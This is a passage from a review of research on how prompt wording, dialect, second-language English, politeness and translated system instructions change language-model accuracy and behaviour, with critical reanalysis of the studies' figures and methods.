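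Statistical tests found that people's ratings of offensiveness also changed with reversed labels, new sets of labels, added definitions and a request for a confidence score. Their choice of emotion changed with misspelt labels and an instruction to be careful. These tests treat the texts as independent, but each person labelled 20 of them, so differences between the groups of people could explain some of the weaker results.

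Changing the labels caused the largest shifts in both people and models. It often changes the task too, since choosing from six grades of offensiveness requires distinctions that choosing from four does not. A model that gave the same distribution of answers in both cases would be ignoring part of the instruction. Models shifted more than people when a label was misspelled or the list was reversed. Those changes leave the choices the same, so the shifts they cause are better evidence of a weakness, though one that people partly share.

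## Regional dialects

Most of the rewordings described so far stay within standard English. A dialect (a regional or social variety) can differ from standard English in grammar, vocabulary, idiom and spelling at once. To test whether a model handles a dialect well, researchers usually take a benchmark with known answers and rewrite its questions in that dialect.

Some researchers pay speakers of a dialect to rewrite prompts in it, which captures idiom. Others use a program that inserts grammatical features by rule. The features usually come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which 84 linguists recorded which of 235 features occur in 77 varieties. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) describes Multi-VALUE, a widely used program that can insert 189 of them. Language models can also do the rewriting. A model translated the questions for *Endive*, a benchmark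 in five dialects, using examples that native speakers had verified.

Whatever the method, the rewritten question keeps the original answer key, so the rewriting must leave that answer correct.

### How Trans-EnV rewrites a question

The broadest test combines the linguists' database with rewriting by a model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, produced versions of six benchmarks in 38 varieties: 18 dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English. For a dialect, the procedure has four steps:

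1. The researchers take the features that eWAVE lists as pervasive or obligatory in that dialect.
2. GPT-4 writes a guideline for each feature, with questions that decide whether the feature can apply to a sentence and instructions for applying it.
3. Gemma 2 27B goes through the features in random order and applies each one that fits.
4. After each edit, Llama 3.3 70B compares the new sentence with the original, and the program discards the edit if the meaning has changed.

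One mathematics problem begins "There are 66 fish in the fish tank." Applying a dialect feature that regularises irregular plurals changes this to "There are 66 fishs in the fish tank." Adding a second feature, "there's" with a plural noun, produces "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank." Neither change affects the correct answer. But a person who regularised this plural would presumably write "fishes", so "fishs" looks more like a typing error than a dialect form.

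For second-language English, the model first replaces difficult words until at most 15% of the vocabulary is above the learner's level, which is either basic or intermediate. It then simplifies the grammar and adds errors typical of one of ten first languages. Lee and colleagues identified those errors by running a grammar checker over learners' essays. They dropped any question the model could not simplify enough, which removed 48% of MMLU at the basic level.

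None of the 18 dialects comes from Asia or Africa, because the researchers kept only the groups of varieties that contained well-known dialects such as Scottish and Australian English. The test therefore includes the English of Tristan da Cunha, an island with about 250 inhabitants, but not Indian or Nigerian English.

### What seven models lost

Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They report that the largest average drops in score were 12.5 percentage points across dialects and 46.3 points across varieties of second-language English. Both were on WinoGrande, where a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. Drops for individual varieties could be larger than the average. In Newfoundland English, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 91.1%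 to 68.3%.

Averaged over all models and dialects, accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on the three reasoning benchmarks (GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and by 1.3 points on the three knowledge benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA). The researchers conclude that reasoning is more sensitive to dialect. But nearly all of the difference comes from WinoGrande, where the average loss was 10.9 points, compared with 2.0 points or less on every other benchmark. Without WinoGrande, the reasoning loss is 1.3 points, the same as the knowledge loss. That figure includes an odd result, in which o4-mini scored 6.6 points higher on HellaSwag in dialect than in standard English. Also excluding that result raises the reasoning loss to 2.0 points.

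Losses were larger for dialects that differ more from standard American English. To measure the difference, Lee and colleagues described each dialect by a list of numbers showing how common each eWAVE feature is, from 0 for absent to 1 for pervasive. They compressed these lists and calculated the distance

d = √Σ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where x is the dialect and s is colloquial American English. Distance and loss were positively correlated, though more strongly on some benchmarks than on others. The researchers attribute the pattern partly to training data. Newfoundland, Welsh and Irish English, which did badly, have fewer speakers than Australian English, which did well. Among second-language varieties, the English of Arabic and Turkish speakers did badly and that of French and Italian speakers did well. Arabic and Turkish also make up less of two large collections of training text than French and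 Italian do.

That explanation is plausible, but this experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one, that scores depend on the number of edits. The distances and the edits come from the same database, so a more distant dialect gets more edits. In GSM8K, the Newfoundland version averages 4.3 edits per question and the south-east England version averages 0.2. About 80% of the south-east England questions are unchanged, so a high score on them is little evidence that a model handles the dialect well.

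The second-language results point the same way. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K at the basic level.

| First language | Edits per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.2 | 86.6% |
| French | 1.2 | 86.1% |
| Turkish | 3.3 | 71.0% |
| Spanish | 3.5 | 70.8% |
| Arabic | 3.1 | 70.2% |

In the four-level difficulty ranking that Lee and colleagues use, Spanish is as close to English as French and Italian are. Spanish text is also plentiful. Yet the model did as badly on the Spanish speakers' version as on the Arabic speakers' version, which has a similar number of edits. The amount of French in the training data is also a poor measure of how much English French speakers have written.

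### Did the questions keep their answers?

The largest losses may come partly from damaged questions. In the table below, the dialect columns are averages over 18 dialects, and the learner columns are averages for basic-level learners across ten first languages.

| Model | GSM8K original | GSM8K dialect | GSM8K learner | WinoGrande original | WinoGrande dialect | WinoGrande learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
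| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 94.0% | 76.7% | 91.1% | 79.4% | 44.6% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 94.2% | 76.5% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91.1% | 89.7% | 75.5% | 86.4% | 74.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 94.1% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 71.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.9% | 93.1% | 75.6% | 83.7% | 71.5% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.1% | 93.3% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 90.5% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 60.6% | 38.5% |

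All seven models average between 72% and 77% on the learner English version of GSM8K, and six of them are within two points of each other. We would expect similar scores if about a fifth of the questions had become unanswerable. If the models had failed because they understood learner English poorly, the stronger ones should have lost less. The similarity is weak evidence by itself, because the models' scores were also fairly close on the original questions.

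The results on WinoGrande are more telling, because every model averages below the 50% or so that guessing would get. The instructions allowed a model to reply "none of the above", which always counted as wrong. A careful model might well have given that reply if an edit had removed the blank or made both options unsuitable. Some of the rewritten questions had therefore probably lost information or their answer, although this is an inference from the scores that nobody has checked directly.

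The validation figures are compatible with it. Human annotators judged 25 edits by Gemma 2 27B, the model that did the rewriting, and found that 23 kept the meaning. If each edit has a probability p of changing the meaning, and errors are independent, the share of questions with at least one such edit after k edits is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.08 and an average of 2.6 edits per question in the learner version, that is about 20%, close to the average 19-point loss on GSM8K. The match is partly luck, since 25 edits are far too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

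The model that checked the edits should have caught some of these errors. When people reviewed 400 of its decisions, its precision was 83.6%, which seems to mean that about one accepted edit in six had changed the meaning. At that rate, nearly 40% of the questions would contain such an edit, though many of the changes would not affect the answer. The checker also had instructions to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions, and a missing preposition is a typical error for speakers of eight of the ten first languages. A wrong preposition can change a mathematics problem, for example if a price rises to $20 instead of by $20.

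Real learners also write ambiguous sentences, but the right response may be to ask what they meant. The rewritten questions are public, so researchers could settle the matter by testing people on the ones that all seven models got wrong.

The dialect results for GSM8K look sounder. Every model stayed within 2.5 points of its original score, a small loss given that the text contains forms such as "fishs".

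### When speakers do the rewriting

Questions that people rewrite in a dialect can be harder for models. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* introduces ReDial, a benchmark for which 13 speakers of African American English rewrote 1,216 questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The speakers had to keep every number, unit and name. A second speaker checked that each question sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect used GPT-4o to help check that nothing essential was missing. In a problem about a school trip, the question became "How much money John be missin' if he got $50".

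| Model | Standard English | African American English | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |

All 13 models lost accuracy, and only Llama 3 8B's loss was small enough to be due to chance. The tests date from late 2024. o1-preview, the only model tested that was trained to reason at length before answering, is the closest to current models.

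Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss comes from the planning questions, which ask for the shortest time in which someone could finish a set of steps. Its score on these fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, and because they are a fifth of the benchmark, they account for about 9 of the points lost. When the prompt also told GPT-4o to think step by step, it scored 76.2% in standard English and 66.2% in dialect. Perhaps the dialect wording made it less likely to work through the steps without being told to. If so, much of the loss came from a change in how the model approached the task rather than a failure to understand it.

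The researchers tried to reproduce the losses artificially. The dialect questions were less predictable to models, with an average perplexity of 17.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 9.4 for the standard ones. When random errors made the standard questions equally unpredictable, Llama 3.1 70B still did better on them than on the dialect questions, so unpredictability does not fully explain the losses. Inserting grammatical features by rule also lowered accuracy, and more features lowered it further, but even the largest number tested lowered it less than the speakers' own rewriting did.

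Idiom may account for part of the gap. The words that best distinguished the two versions included "up", "gon" and "gotta", often in phrases that the rules don't cover. For example, the standard prompt asks the model to encode its answer between two markers, while a speaker wrote "wrap it up". GPT-4o also misread an instruction that, like the tenant's indirect request, was not phrased as a command. The instruction began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name, but GPT-4o took it as a general statement and did not use the name.

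Other differences could also have contributed. The speakers added conversational openings, and at least one published sample contains a typing error, "tehn" for "then". Since speakers wrote only one version of each question, the dialect is hard to separate from the writer's habits.

### Different methods, different losses

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model convert whole questions into African American English. The prompt explained 11 grammatical features and excluded spellings that imitate pronunciation. Native speakers rated the sentences 8 out of 10 for realism on average. Seven models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4 Turbo, then answered 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions in both the original and converted versions. Average accuracy was lower on the converted questions, by 11.0 points in social science,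 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and technology, and 3.8 in logic.

These losses are much larger than others have found on MMLU. GPT-4o-mini lost 1.2 points on Trans-EnV's African American English version, and 1.8 points when Multi-VALUE inserted the dialect's features by rule. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, lost 14.2 points in social science in Zhou and colleagues' test. For the same dialect and benchmark, the rewriting method seems to matter more than the model.

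One possible reason is that the conversion changed technical terms, as some synonym tests do. This would explain why the loss was smallest on logic questions, which contain few such terms. When Zhou and colleagues converted questions back to standard English, 93.7% had the same meaning as the original, so about 6% may have changed meaning, too few to explain the whole loss. Free conversion may also be closer to how people use the dialect, in which case the smaller figures are misleading.

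The models' explanations changed as well as their answers. Zhou and colleagues scored them with a standard readability formula based on sentence and word length, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text. Explanations for the dialect questions scored 5 to 11 points higher. For several models, this moved them from college level to about the last year of high school. The users had not asked for simpler text, though some readers might prefer it.

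Models handle some dialects better than others. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested several models on questions in African American English and a West African variety. Their early results show a notable drop in accuracy for one of the two.

### Which features do the damage

Rule-based programs can insert one dialect feature at a time, so they are useful for finding out which features cause errors. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks in six dialects, including Indian and Singaporean English. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

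The reported losses of up to about 20% are misleading because they cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. In Singaporean English, for example, Gemma 2B got 21.5% of those MMLU questions wrong, but its accuracy over all the questions was 34.1% in both dialects because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. It was probably guessing much of the time.

Over all questions, the losses were modest. The table gives the points that GPT-4o-mini lost.

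| Dialect | Google search questions (BoolQ) | Science exams (SciQ) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Appalachian English | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Southern US English | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| African American English | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Indian English | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Singaporean English | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Pan and colleagues single out three features: "it" in place of "there", a missing form of "to be" before a noun, and "y'all". On questions that contain one of these features and that the model had answered correctly in standard English, each feature accounts for at least 45% of the dialect's total loss. For instance, when "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" became "is it a difference", GPT-4o-mini's answer changed from no to yes. The effect of "y'all" is harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini also got a request to construct a confidence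 interval wrong when it contained "y'all", though the word hardly affects the request's meaning.

A dialect feature's effect on overall accuracy depends on both how often it occurs and how much it lowers accuracy when it does. Replacing "there" with "it" lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions it applied to, but those were only 5% of the total, so overall accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. Leaving out prepositions, a feature of Singaporean English, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points where it applied, but it affected 86% of the questions and reduced overall accuracy by about a point. Leaving out articles did very little harm. A developer training a model on particular features would do better to start with missing prepositions than with the three features the researchers chose.

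Dialect features may also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Leaving out prepositions, leaving out forms of "to be" and using the Singaporean relative marker "one" each lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points on 4,452 questions where all three could apply. Together they lowered scores by 2.0 points, more than the sum of 1.2. But on questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, leaving out both prepositions and forms of "to be" lowered scores by less than the sum of the two separate effects, so the evidence for compounding is mixed.

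Dialect can also affect answers that are neither right nor wrong. Lacalamita asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B to recommend films and to judge whether sharing certain information in education was appropriate. Small grammatical changes to the prompt had minimal effects. Rewriting the whole prompt in a dialect or adding typing errors shifted the recommendations towards more generic, highly rated films and made the privacy judgements stricter.

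### Do the test questions resemble real speech?

Nobody uses every feature of their dialect in every sentence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with African American speakers. They chose interviews in which the interviewer was also African American and knew the speaker well, since people tend to speak more formally to strangers. A linguist looked for five well-known grammatical features, such as "she fun" for "she is fun" and "he be walking" for a habitual action. Thirty-seven excerpts contained none of the five, and only 22 contained more than one. Counting each feature at most once per turn, the linguist found 106 instances in 500 turns.

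The ReDial problem about the school trip is much denser in dialect features, with "been raisin'", "done ask", "gon' be coverin'" and "be missin'" in three sentences. People may well use more dialect when asked to write in it than they otherwise would, so ReDial's losses probably apply to requests with the most dialect features rather than to typical ones. Trans-EnV, despite its faults, may be more realistic in this respect, since it left 45% of the GSM8K questions unchanged in its African American English version.

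The comparison is rough. The five features do not include vocabulary, idiom or pronunciation, so an excerpt with none of the five can still be recognisably African American English. The annotator did not speak the dialect. The recordings are also of conversations between people, who may write differently when they type a request to a chatbot.

Written dialect also has spellings that synthetic versions lack. A real message in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) has "dats thee" for "that's the" and "WRK" for "working". GPT-4's dialect version of the message has tidy apostrophes and ordinary spelling. ChatGPT's version also changes the meaning, from the only thing that was working to "the only thing keepin' me going". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models make grammatical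 mistakes and reinforce stereotypes when they attempt such varieties. A test built from model output may therefore contain errors that no speaker would make and leave out the unusual spellings that break words into odd tokens.

Newer models can recognise the dialect quite well. In De Timmerman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning found nearly all the excerpts that contained each feature. Depending on the prompt, 74% to 85% of its detections were correct, compared with 49% to 57% without reasoning. But models rarely use the dialect. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked three model versions to continue the conversations, between 5.0% and 7.5% of the new turns contained at least one of the features, compared with 14% of the speakers' actual next turns. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six open models, which favour standard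 American English even when the user writes in African American English.

A reply in standard English is acceptable, and many users may want one. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which African American English speakers liked chatbots less the more dialect the chatbots used. But it is a failure when a user wants help with a text in dialect, such as a line of dialogue, and the model changes the text to standard English without being asked.

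Tests with language from real speakers avoid many of these problems. *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding* (Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, 2025) used existing dialogues in different varieties rather than rewritten text, and still found that models did worse for communities that do not use a mainstream dialect. In another study, which Lacalamita describes, models had to identify what American, Nigerian and Indian speakers wanted in a dialogue. The gap between the varieties was about 1% before the models' final training on human preferences and as much as 17.1% after it. This training improved results overall, but it helped most with American English. This comparison supports the training-data explanation better than the correlation in Trans-EnV does, because it tests the same models before and after a change in training.

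People in different places say different things, so when a test compares their conversations, a gap in model performance can come from harder or less familiar conversations as well as from the dialect. The most convincing test would have the same people request a set task twice, once however they liked and once in standard English.

### Dialects of other languages

Evidence is much scarcer outside English, partly because the tools don't transfer. eWAVE covers only English, and Lee and colleagues note that extending their method to another language would require new linguistic resources and guidelines.

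*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025), one of the broader studies, tests how consistently LLM judges rate toxicity across 60 varieties from 10 groups of related languages. It uses texts produced through synthetic changes and human-assisted translation. Platforms use toxicity ratings to decide which posts to remove, and earlier automatic systems wrongly flagged African American English as toxic more often than other English text. But toxicity ratings are weak evidence of whether a model can follow an instruction in Swiss German or Moroccan Arabic. Results for English dialects are also a poor guide, because some of those dialects differ from standard English in only a few features per sentence, whereas a speaker of standard German may not understand Swiss German at all.

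## Cultural habits of asking and second-language English

Two people who write the same standard English may ask for the same thing differently because they learned different conventions for making requests. People writing in a second language also carry over patterns from their first. The tenant with the landlord's letter could write either version in each row below.

| What differs | One version | Another version |
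|---|---|---|
| Command or hint | Summarize this letter in three sentences. | A three-sentence summary of this letter would really help me. |
| Politeness | Summarize this letter in three sentences. | So sorry to bother you, but could you possibly summarize this letter in three sentences? |
| Order | Summarize this letter in three sentences. It's from my landlord and I have to reply soon. | My landlord sent me this letter and I have to reply soon. Summarize it in three sentences. |
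| First language | Please summarize this letter in three sentences. | Please summarize letter in three sentence. |

The last version is typical of speakers of Chinese, which has no articles and rarely marks plurals.

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compares chatbot prompts from 2023 and 2025 and finds that commands and questions are about equally common among direct requests. The samples also contain several hundred indirect requests from each year.

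A hint works only if the reader knows the convention behind it. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of English–Japanese translation, says that people in Japan often communicate indirectly and avoid open refusals. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tests whether models recognise hints that come with a picture. The models rarely missed English hints for cultural reasons, but they often mistook Korean requests for remarks, even when they had largely understood the words and the scene. The causes included unfamiliar food customs, differences between generations and words that imitate sounds. Korean speakers may use similar hints when they write English, where the language gives a model even less sign that a Korean convention applies.

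### Hints, formal requests and background

In their study of email assistants, Chen and colleagues also used ToolTalk, a set of 50 conversations in which an assistant acts by calling software tools. A conversation counts as a success only if the assistant makes every required call and no wrong ones. The table shows the success rate with the original requests and the change in percentage points with each rewording.

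| Wording | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-5.4-mini | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Indirect | −22.4 | −19.7 | −14.3 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −16.7 | −3.5 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −6.0 | −3.3 |
| Emotional | −8.7 | +3.3 | −4.7 |
| Ungrammatical | −9.3 | −17.3 | −9.3 |

Hints severely lowered the scores of all three models, including the strongest. The smaller losses are harder to interpret because one conversation accounts for two points. Even a concise rewrite, which the researchers included as a harmless control, lowered gpt-5.6-terra's score by 9.0 points.

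The same model's performance fell much less when it only had to answer questions about an email archive. Hints lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points and formal wording by 1.0, though the second drop could be chance. A question still looks like a question even when it is polite or roundabout, but a model may not recognise a roundabout command as one.

Chen and colleagues think that models do less when a request is less explicit, and the grammar of the rewrites fits this explanation. Formal rewrites usually kept the verb that names the action but often moved it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could forward the report." Indirect rewrites kept that verb as the main verb in at most 12.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues could test the explanation more directly by moving the verb and changing nothing else.

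Background information can also make it harder for an assistant to find the right email. When the researchers surrounded a question with chatter, accuracy on the email archive fell by 26.0 points if the assistant searched with BM25, which matches words. The extra words pushed the right email out of the top five results. With SPLADE, which learns how much weight to give each word, accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. A company can therefore avoid most of this loss by changing the search method, without replacing the language model. However, the test added irrelevant text, so it doesn't show whether useful background works better before or after the question.

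### Politeness and tone

Studies disagree on whether politeness improves accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It scored 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout generally did better with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones. Only a few of those differences were statistically significant, all of them in humanities subjects such as philosophy and law and none of them for Gemini.

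The first result is weak evidence, since four points on 50 questions is only two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of the noise. GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone and averaged 88.5% with very polite prompts and 88.6% with flattering ones. The very polite score ranged from 87.7% to 89.8% across runs. Tone probably has little effect on multiple-choice accuracy in these models, but none of them is among the strongest of late 2026.

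Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, compared five tones in English, Hindi and Spanish. They collected 22,500 responses from Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3, and scored each response from 0 to 1. These are the averages over the five models:

| Tone | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
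| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain how quantum entanglement works?" | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Blunt challenge | "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Plain command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

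Mehta and colleagues conclude that courteous or direct prompts work best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. The English averages support directness but not courtesy, because friendly prompts did worst. The Hindi result depends on Llama 3. Without that model, deferential prompts lead plain commands by only 0.526 to 0.523. The Spanish result is more consistent, because all five models scored highest with the blunt challenge.

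These scores, however, are averages of eight automatic measures, such as grammar, readability, conciseness and lack of toxicity, and do not measure whether the explanations were correct. The readability formula and the grammar classifier were designed for English, which makes the Hindi and Spanish scores doubtful. The table therefore doesn't show that Spanish speakers will get better answers by being rude.

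### Commands in four languages

Developers also make requests of a model, through hidden instructions that it receives before the user's message. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) tested whether such instructions work equally well in different languages. Mason took the instructions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate them into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Mason then wrote 22 probes, each an English user message that tests whether a model obeys one of the instructions. Every model answered each probe three times. An average score of 1 would mean full compliance.

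| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

The same Spanish translation lowered Haiku's compliance and raised Mistral's. Translation could also completely change compliance with a single instruction. Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin on an instruction restricting which tools the model may use while saving code changes. Mason reports the reverse for Gemini, but the paper later gives Gemini 0.00 on this instruction in every language, so the reported reversal is unreliable.

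Mason's explanation is social register. A command such as "NEVER do this" exercises authority, and its force may differ between languages. In English, removing any one instruction made Haiku comply less overall, so the instructions seemed to reinforce each other. In Spanish, removing most of them made it comply more, so they seemed to interfere with each other. Mason then rewrote the instruction about saving code as a list of facts, with labels such as "Disabled" and "Required", which cut the variance in that instruction's scores across languages by 81%. Rewriting three of the Spanish instructions in the same way also made Haiku's instructions reinforce each other more, including some that Mason had not rewritten.

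Twenty-two probes are too few to establish this explanation. Moving one probe from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.045, so Mistral's gain of 0.062 in Spanish is equivalent to fewer than one and a half probes making that change. The 81% reduction has a p-value of 0.045, or 1 in 22, which means the rewritten instruction changed more than the 21 others. If even one of them had changed as much, the result would not have been significant.

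Translation also explains some of the differences. Haiku's score on an instruction to use a tool called Explore fell from 1.00 in English to 0.22 in Spanish. Mason notes that the translation turned the tool's name into an ordinary verb. This probe accounts for about 30% of Haiku's loss in Spanish. No native speaker checked the translations. The rewriting changed layout as well as grammar, so it doesn't isolate the effect of commands. The models also graded some of their own answers, on 7 of the 22 probes according to one passage and on 18 according to another.

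The experiment does show that developers can't assume a translated instruction will work as well as the original, or that a translation that works for one model will work for another. To test the idea about register, researchers would need many more instructions, translations checked by native speakers, and rewrites that turn commands into statements and change nothing else.

### Degrees of fluency

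Trans-EnV's large losses on second-language English may come partly from damaged questions. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took a different approach. They built FABLE, a collection of writing requests at several levels of fluency, such as requests for emails, summaries and stories. It began with about 174,000 real prompts in English and Chinese. Qwen3-32B translated Chinese prompts into English several times each, following instructions about how good the English should be on five dimensions:

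- content, or how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- organization, or the order and coherence of the text
- vocabulary
- language use, meaning grammar and sentence construction
- mechanics, meaning spelling, punctuation and layout

Each dimension has four levels, from very poor to excellent. After the researchers removed faulty translations, 190,911 variants remained. Two versions of one request ask for an email of about 120 words on Chinese food. The version at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the version at a higher level, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

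The researchers gave 5,000 of the variants to 34 open-weight models, which ranged from Qwen3.5-0.8B to models with 70 billion parameters. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each response on a five-point scale. It saw a careful translation of the original request instead of the altered one, so awkward English in the prompt could not directly affect its judgement. The researchers then fitted the equation

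Q = α + β₁C + β₂V + β₃L + β₄M + β₅ log₁₀(S) + controls,

where Q is the quality of the response, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the other letters are the prompt's scores for content, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. They left out organization because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. The controls are the lengths of the prompt and response and the family of the model.

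Each additional point a prompt scored on any of the four dimensions was associated with a response that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and language use. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effects add up, a prompt at the lowest level on all four dimensions would get a response 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a prompt at the highest level. This is a large difference on a five-point scale, but few real prompts would differ so much.

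The models copied few spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses. But in a separate test with Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, prompts with weaker content, organization or vocabulary received responses that were weaker in the same respects. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is limited may therefore get one that is correctly spelled but thin or badly organized. Some of this similarity may come from the subject, however, since a request about contract law probably has a richer vocabulary than one about breakfast, and so does a good response to it.

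Content is the most problematic dimension because it involves more than wording. At the lowest level, the researchers instructed Qwen3-32B to make the ideas vague or even off topic. If a prompt loses a detail as a result, the model cannot supply it but the judge still grades the answer on it, so part of the effect may come from missing information. When people rated how well 100 of the translations kept the original meaning, the average was 4.13 out of 5. The ratings had almost no correlation with the requested content level, so the loss of meaning was probably not severe.

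A second problem is that the equation compares different requests, not just versions of the same request. A prompt with a high content score may come from someone who explained more in the first place. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, using the three models from the mirroring test. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better responses, but organization made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses. Comparing all the versions of each request would be more convincing, and FABLE already contains the prompts needed to do this.

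The judge's scores agreed only moderately with the average scores of two human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.55 on 100 responses. Random errors by the judge would make the results less precise but would not create an effect, whereas a bias toward elaborate writing could create one. FABLE also covers only one first language, and a model rather than learners produced its errors. It is good evidence that less fluent prompts tend to get somewhat worse responses from open models, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the English itself.

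### When answers should vary and when they should agree

Many everyday questions, such as what to have for breakfast, have no single correct answer, so a tester can compare a model's answers with each other instead. ELOQUENT, a European series of shared tasks, does this by publishing sets of prompts that research teams run on models of their choice.

*ELOQUENT 2024 — Robustness Task* (Sahlgren, Karlgren and colleagues, 2024) used 15 sets of prompts that varied in formality, vocabulary, spelling or dialect. Five models answered the English versions, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the similarity of each model's answers from 0 to 5. Three requests for a notice about a Dungeons & Dragons game, one very polite and another in dialect ("Can I av an ad"), got similar answers, with ratings from 3 to 5. But when the request was for help with the rules of football, four of the models explained American football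 to someone playing with "college" friends and soccer to someone playing with "university" friends.

That difference may be reasonable, because "college" is a clue that the user is American. Other sets were not equivalent. One replaced post-traumatic stress disorder with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and all five models correctly gave different advice but got a rating of 1 for it. The total scores therefore penalise some good answers.

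*Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* (Karlgren, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers answers to 18 questions about values and habits, collected under 35 combinations of model, language and style. Answers about breakfast often suited the language, with beans in Spanish and rye bread in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Answers about whether honesty or politeness matters more were nearly always noncommittal, though three of the 35 answers favored honesty and none favored politeness.

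For the same task, Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote the English questions in nine styles for GPT-4.1. The model then rated how similar its answers were to those it gave to the original questions. The average was 3.50 out of 5 for polite wording and 3.39 for aggressive wording. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers did not measure how similar two answers to an identical question would be. They also looked closely at one question, which asked the model to rank six values for society. The aggressive version got a reordered list without the explanations in the original answer, while the polite version got a discussion of several possible priorities but no single ranking.

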